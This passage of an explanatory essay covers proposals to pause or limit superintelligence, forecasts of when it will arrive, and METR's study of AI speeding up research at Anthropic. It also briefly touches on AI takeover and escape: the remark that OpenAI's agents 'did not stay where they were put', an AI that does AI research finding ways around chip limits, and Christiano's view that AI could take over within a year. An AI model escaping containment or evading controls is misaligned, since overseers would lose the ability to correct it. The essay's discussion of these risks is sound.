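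The hazard might also change before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, because they could spread the means to make biological weapons or help start a major war. New medicines, by contrast, take years to test. He counts this as a reason to keep any pause after AGI short. Governments could also lower the hazard without a superintelligence, by restricting the weaker systems.

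### Proposals to delay or limit AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, describes the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

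During that decade, companies in several countries would keep building more capable AI, but slowly. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, say the time would go towards solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year. The two governments would put nearly all their AI chips in sites the other side could audit, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection.

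A ten-year delay is sensible in Binder's model. With a background hazard of 0.1% and a 20% risk from superintelligence that falls by 10% a year, it gets nearly three-quarters of the benefit of the ideal 30-year wait. About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime, some of whom an earlier superintelligence might have saved. But launching at once means 1.6 billion expected deaths. The delay lowers the total to roughly 1.2 billion, including the ordinary deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those by arriving earlier.

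The political problem may be harder than calculating the risks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that its plan requires American leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that it has to shape their relations with China. The reader also thought a government that accepted this might simply take over the AI companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants a much longer halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring by inspectors. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained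 with about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>20</sup> in nine years, far below either limit. A treaty that banned only large training runs would therefore fail within about a decade unless inspectors monitored ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

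The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that no government is ready to sign it. In Binder's model, a halt that runs 20 years too long lowers humanity's chance of survival by only about one percentage point, so decades of caution are easy to defend from an impersonal perspective, but much harder to defend to a 70-year-old who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing.

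AI companies have made looser proposals. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

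This is closer to Bostrom's policy of launching when the tests look good than to a delay of fixed length. It could mean a long wait if the safeguards proved difficult, or none if the labs judged them adequate straight away. The labs have more to gain from going ahead than humanity as a whole does, so they would probably accept a higher risk. Plan A and the draft treaty instead give the decision to governments that can inspect one another, though governments that fear their rivals may also accept too much risk.

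The sharpest disagreement is over when to stop. Bostrom thinks any pause may be best as late as possible, when researchers can study the real system and AI may already have improved medicine. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous AI exists, they argue, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and an AI that can do AI research may find ways around limits on chips. A late pause also requires the AI to stay where its makers put it while they study it, and OpenAI's agents did not stay where they were put.

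## How far off superintelligence is

People who give different dates for superintelligence are often forecasting different events. An AI that can write all of a company's software might appear years before one that matches every human expert. Even the second would not be superintelligent, because superintelligence requires being much better than the best humans.

### Milestones that forecasts confuse

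The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, distinguishes four milestones and defines the early ones by what an AI company would be willing to give up. The definitions below follow *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and the project's other posts.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
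| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The table leaves out AGI because people use the term for several of its entries. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about a system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is easier than matching the top experts, but the system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A company could therefore have a dangerous and far more capable AI in its own data centres before AGI arrived by the institute's definition.

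The first two milestones concern only the work of AI companies. Automated researchers might soon build something that outperforms experts in every other field, which would be Good's intelligence explosion. They might instead stall, if other fields need data or experience that AI companies don't have. As of late 2026, much of the disagreement about dates is about this step from automated AI research to superintelligence.

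### Medians and distributions

A forecaster's median is the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 for superintelligence while one gives it a 2% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 20%. A government deciding how fast to prepare should care more about those probabilities than about the median.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are also lopsided, because it can't arrive before tomorrow but could take a century or never come. The single most likely year, called the mode, therefore tends to fall before the median. This has caused confusion about *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, reports that Kokotajlo still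 considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion but had already moved to a median of 2028, and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

### Older surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups, mostly AI researchers, when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 people replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and thought superintelligence would probably follow within 30 years.

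AI Impacts, a research group, has since run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asked them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Most of the shift therefore came between the last two surveys, in the year ChatGPT became famous.

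Some respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Such a large difference from one word is a good reason not to rely on any single date from these surveys.

### The expert panel

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which also supplied the 2026 estimates of catastrophic risk in an earlier section. Its experts are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute surveys them every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is based on the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

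The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' real halfway point is therefore in the late 2050s, although "2050" is the number that people will quote. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from different questions.)

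The panel has come to expect a larger impact from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

In 2025 the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The question drew heavy criticism because it had asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who was 51% sure of an unmistakable leap in AI's abilities could sensibly answer 51%, their own probability of the leap, or 100%, the share of the vote they thought most likely. The institute accepted the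 point and rewrote the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author of the report replied that people could choose "slow" as the best match for anything even slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The voting problem doesn't affect the institute's June 2026 forecasts of catastrophe, because the institute asked what would happen if progress were slow or rapid, rather than how likely each was.

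Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update noted that the median date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was February 2033. Metaculus defines AGI differently from the panel, which may explain part of the gap.

### What drives the AI Futures Project's model

The project's current model dates from December 2025. It first extrapolates a trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then calculates how much AI research speeds up as machines take over more of the labour, allowing for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

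The speed of this loop depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. An AI that codes well but tests bad ideas will waste computing power. Lifland, comparing two of the forecasts for the AI Futures Project, called the rate at which AIs gain taste by far the most important parameter for the period after coding is automated. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. With Lifland's value, Kokotajlo's forecast puts superintelligence 1.75 years after automated coding instead of 1 year.

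The December model put full coding automation about three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026 the project's forecasts had moved part of the way back. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from data published by METR, a research organisation that measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also now thought that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year rather than three, which at the new rate brings the forecast forward by about another six months.

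That second change was a judgement about how impressive a new model seemed, and nobody knows what time horizon full automation really requires. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore put most weight on a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now *U*, an automated coder needs *U*\*, and uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, then the wait in months is

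*d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. But present uplift is disputed, although people could in principle measure it today. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who liked working with AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had put it at about 4. If Kokotajlo's other guesses are kept, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, a difference of 20 months.

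The project bases all its dates on the assumption that AI companies go as fast as they technically can, so a government slowing them down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

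The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR had better access than any other outsider, but readers have to trust much of its assessment without seeing the evidence.

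Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

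They tried several methods. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's result gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use evidence from the same company over the same few months. They also say they could not establish why their model had been so wrong, so it is odd to rely on a corrected version for a date only months away.

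In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in the speed of AI progress to estimate how much AI has sped up each researcher. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra speed must come from software, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by three. Researchers find better software by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. On the simple assumption that the two matter equally, and that experimental compute stays on its old trend, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a speed-up of about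 tenfold for each researcher. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this reasoning after initially accepting it. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, and a company whose researchers were becoming more productive would have strong reason to give them more compute. By one estimate, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would multiply overall progress by 1.24, even with no further help from AI.

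Tadepalli also thinks the reported speed-ups are far too large to believe. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep using the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

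The objection about experimental compute seems right, and it matters for the forecast because a company can't keep buying chips at twice the usual rate for long, whereas help from AI could keep compounding. The OpenAI comparison is weaker because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true figure for Anthropic is probably well above 1.3 and well below twelve, a range that gives little basis for predicting whether the loop will take one year or ten.

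METR's evidence also doesn't show whether an AI that excels at AI research will go on to excel at everything else, as Tadepalli points out. Someone who doubted that step in October had no reason to stop doubting it in November. Many people still changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

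### How earlier forecasts have fared

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd published *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

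Several forecasts for the end of 2026 had already failed, or nearly so, months before the date:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14%, median expert | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success | 3.4 hours, median expert | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
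| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts made the third forecast in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. A new Anthropic model more than doubled that record before the survey closed. Todd had expected more progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel did and had forecast 97% for 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test soon after the survey closed, which was the score experts had forecast for 2030. But the test then had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each additional problem solved adds nearly seven percentage points, so a small improvement can look like years of progress.

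The same post mentions the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They also underestimated progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI reached it in July 2025. These forecasters are among those whose low estimates of the chance of extinction from AI appeared earlier. Their record undercuts any of those estimates that were low because AI seemed far off. It doesn't show that the estimates are too low, since a forecaster who misjudges when AI will arrive can still be right about its effects.

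Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated AI by 20 points on a test of computer hacking, but overestimated it on a test of fixing software faults, where they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They have done worst on tests with clear right answers, where AI has improved fastest, and much better on the economy at large.

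*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction and found that, overall, it was about 65% of what the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a software test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. By August the project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

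They were grading their own work, and the grades depend on difficult judgments. In February, the measure furthest behind the scenario included how much AI was speeding up software research. It lagged partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In November, relying on METR's report, the same group judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI research probably did accelerate in between, but such a large change in nine months also suggests that nobody measures the speed-up well.

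Even careful forecasters who expect fast AI progress have underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December the best AI would complete software tasks that take people 24 hours about half the time, with an 80% chance that the figure would be under 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, up from 5. But METR had so few long tasks left to test it on that the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the best measure of progress is becoming less reliable when it matters most.

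### Reasons for later dates

Progress so far has depended on rapid growth in computing power, which can't continue at the same rate indefinitely because chips, electricity and money are limited. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that at 65% of *AI 2027*'s pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. To account for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it back by about a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also estimated in February that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. If so, a good deal of recent progress came from using computing power better.

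Data may be a harder limit. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so an AI can practise on millions of problems without a human teacher. Nobody can check a business strategy or a diplomatic approach that way, and the results may take years to appear. Sceptics therefore expect a gap between automated AI research and AI that beats the best people at everything. An optimist can reply that automated researchers would work on this problem and might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, as humans do. Neither side has much evidence, because no AI is yet capable enough to test the argument.

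The speed-up that METR measured doesn't settle this either. Lorica notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier real work. Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind as another reason for doubt. Some observers no longer considered it a leading AI company, but its newest models now roughly match its rivals' public ones, even though its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If automated research already decided who led, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. But Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, so this is only modest evidence.

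Mathematics is the strongest evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has seen. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, though nobody has formally validated the result yet. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and admits to having expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

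Success in mathematics was arguably always likely to come first, because answers are easiest to check there, but hardly anyone said so in 2024. The researchers who forecast 2054 knew that proofs could be checked, and they still seem to have been off by 28 years. Their mistake should make people less confident in forecasts of what AI won't do in other fields, including forecasts based on how hard the answers are to check.

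Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from adoption, which is slow because people have to change their habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people and regulators are strict. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, since human power has always come from tools and institutions as well as brains, and people will have AI tools too.

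The economic figures support them so far, since AI has changed output and employment very little. But a commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that revenue growth should count for much more than stories of businesses struggling with AI, and that it suggests many businesses are adopting AI quickly. Adoption can be fast while the effect on the economy is still small, because $100 billion is a huge sum for two young companies but a tiny part of the world economy.

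Slow adoption is mostly irrelevant to superintelligence, though, because an AI company can use AI in its own research without permission from a hospital or regulator, and its staff are keen to use it. The company could build a superintelligence while most offices were still learning to use older AI. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would delay superintelligence itself only if AI research also had to wait on the outside world, for instance because the AI had to learn medicine or politics by practising them. Whether it would have to wait is another form of the dispute about data.

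## Whether a distant date is a reason to set the risk aside

Many people think that if superintelligence is still decades away, we can ignore it for now. Their best-known argument is Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which comes from a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng, who was then building AI at the Chinese company Baidu, said he wasn't trying to stop AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might be dying of pollution on Mars in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he was more worried about machines taking people's jobs.

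Ng used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). A version quoted by Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Put together, these remarks make an argument with four premises:

1. Superintelligence is far off.
2. Work done now would not make it safer.
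3. There will be clear warning, with enough time left to prepare.
4. Nearer problems deserve the effort.
5. So superintelligence can wait.

The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is persuasive because all four premises are plainly true in that case. Nobody lives there, we know too little about future colonies to plan for them, a population grows slowly enough for people to count it, and there is plenty of suffering on Earth to deal with first. Superintelligence might be just as distant and still differ in the other three respects.

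### Distance alone

The first premise doesn't support the conclusion without the others. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made this point in 2014 in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They imagined a superior alien civilisation telling us it would arrive in a few decades. We would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but they thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. Bryan Walsh, in the extract in Literary Hub, uses the same analogy (crediting it to Hawking alone) against experts who treat "not soon" as "never".

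The analogy shows that a date decades away is no excuse for doing nothing, but it assumes we know that the danger is coming and roughly when. The aliens have told us both, and we have no such message about superintelligence, so preparation is less urgent than in the story. It is also more useful, because people can decide not to build a superintelligence, or influence what kind they build, whereas we can't stop the aliens from coming.

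Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, tried to support the first premise with a survey. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI association when we would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

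Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was dangerous, but Nick Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

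They were right about this. Etzioni's question was also too blunt, since someone who saw a 45% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could still have answered "more than 25 years". In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not address the climate comparison. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. So the two sides disagreed more about how urgent the risk was than about whether anyone should study it.

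People now call nearer dates "distant" than they did before ChatGPT. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, repeats an observation by the policy researcher Helen Toner. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might come in 10 to 20 years, so we should start preparing. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of it coming in the next 30 years and thought preparation was premature. Many in the second group now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

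### Whether early work would help

Ng said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away. Ord, who worries about the risk a great deal, gives the best defence of this premise in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He writes that we are nearsighted about time. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn that a different kind matters more, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If they had waited, they would have known better what to work on.

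Ord gives four considerations in favour of starting early. Changing course does more good the earlier it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Some labour also produces more labour, since an hour spent recruiting people early on might yield a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the last minute won't speed it up much.

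Ord therefore concluded that people should first build up skills, money and influence, and leave most of the specific research for later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the risk was real, or that would make the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

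Events since then fit this fairly well. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, so a researcher who spent the previous three years on making the leading designs safe would have studied the wrong ones. Field-building did much better. When Ord first met Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord had no idea what that meant. It now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments are keen to consult. (One success picked out with hindsight is weak evidence, of course.)

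The danger of studying the wrong design is also limited. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* agrees that alignment research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques its makers will use. But it points out that some of the research doesn't depend on the design. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply to a later Etzioni article, adds that researchers could try to find out which designs would be easiest to make safe. That is useful only if they do it long before anyone builds a superintelligence, since companies won't readily abandon a design they have spent billions on.

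So the second premise is partly right about technical research and wrong about most other preparation. How early technical research has to start depends on how much of it must happen in sequence. Ord was least sure about this consideration, though his examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years. Most alignment work can wait if it resembles those examples, but not if it is more like developing a new branch of science.

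Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that people who see nothing useful to do should first read the existing research proposals and, if those seem worthless, spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something better. Ng's remark shows that he had no ideas about what to do, not that there was nothing to do.

### Whether the warning would be clear

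Nielsen describes the usual strategy of dealing with problems as they arise. This worked for the ozone hole, which led to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. But the damage to the ozone layer grew over years, scientists could measure it, and the layer could recover. A self-improving AI might give no comparable sign until it was too strong to stop.

Yudkowsky's more specific objection draws on how fire alarms work. He argues that an alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for going. This works even though most alarms are false and an alarm therefore isn't very good evidence of a fire. He describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the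 time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the signs of AGI will be like the smoke, so that people will always be able to argue about them and will look to each other before acting.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky accepts that these cases are hand-picked and that plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right. But he argues that a confident prediction feels the same to the person making it whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

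At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun like "it" refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. The researchers had been much more confident about the distant future than about the next two years, even though they knew far more about the next two years.

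In February 2020, Etzioni offered what Yudkowsky had said was missing, a list of signs. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Victories at Go or poker didn't count, because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the whole article, which names four signs:

| Etzioni's sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
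| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly here: AI agents design and run many machine-learning experiments, but people still set most of the goals |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do | Arguably here in some cities, where driverless taxis carry paying passengers, but not on all roads |
| AI doctors match human ones across a wide range of tasks | Not yet: chatbots can interview patients and suggest diagnoses, but human doctors still do most of the job |
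| AI can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Here |

To illustrate the last sign, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. Any leading chatbot now handles such questions easily.

So one of these warning signs has clearly appeared and two others seem to be appearing, but there is still no agreement that AGI is near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs, and that AI has since managed all of them without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. The page gives a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI reached that standard in 2025, but this did not persuade most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts that AGI was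 near.

Those experts may be right, and the supposed signs may have been unreliable. Yudkowsky's theory is also hard to refute, because he expects people to keep arguing until very near the end, and they would also be arguing if the end were far away. But the third premise depends on a warning that people recognise and act on, and the record so far gives little reason to expect one.

Etzioni also wrote that once a canary collapsed, we would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He did not estimate how much time that would be, but the warning would be useful only if it left enough time for this work. *Response to Oren Etzioni* compares waiting for such a warning to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun to spread.

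A better version of Etzioni's idea would attach a plan to each sign, so that people knew beforehand what to do when it appeared. *Artificial Canaries* describes a prototype method for choosing such signs, both for progress towards human-level AI and for uses of AI that could undermine democracy. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested something similar, noting that people obey fire alarms partly because they practised as children. People would have to draw up and practise the plan before the warning came, so anyone who relies on the third premise has work to do now.

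### Whether nearer problems deserve the effort

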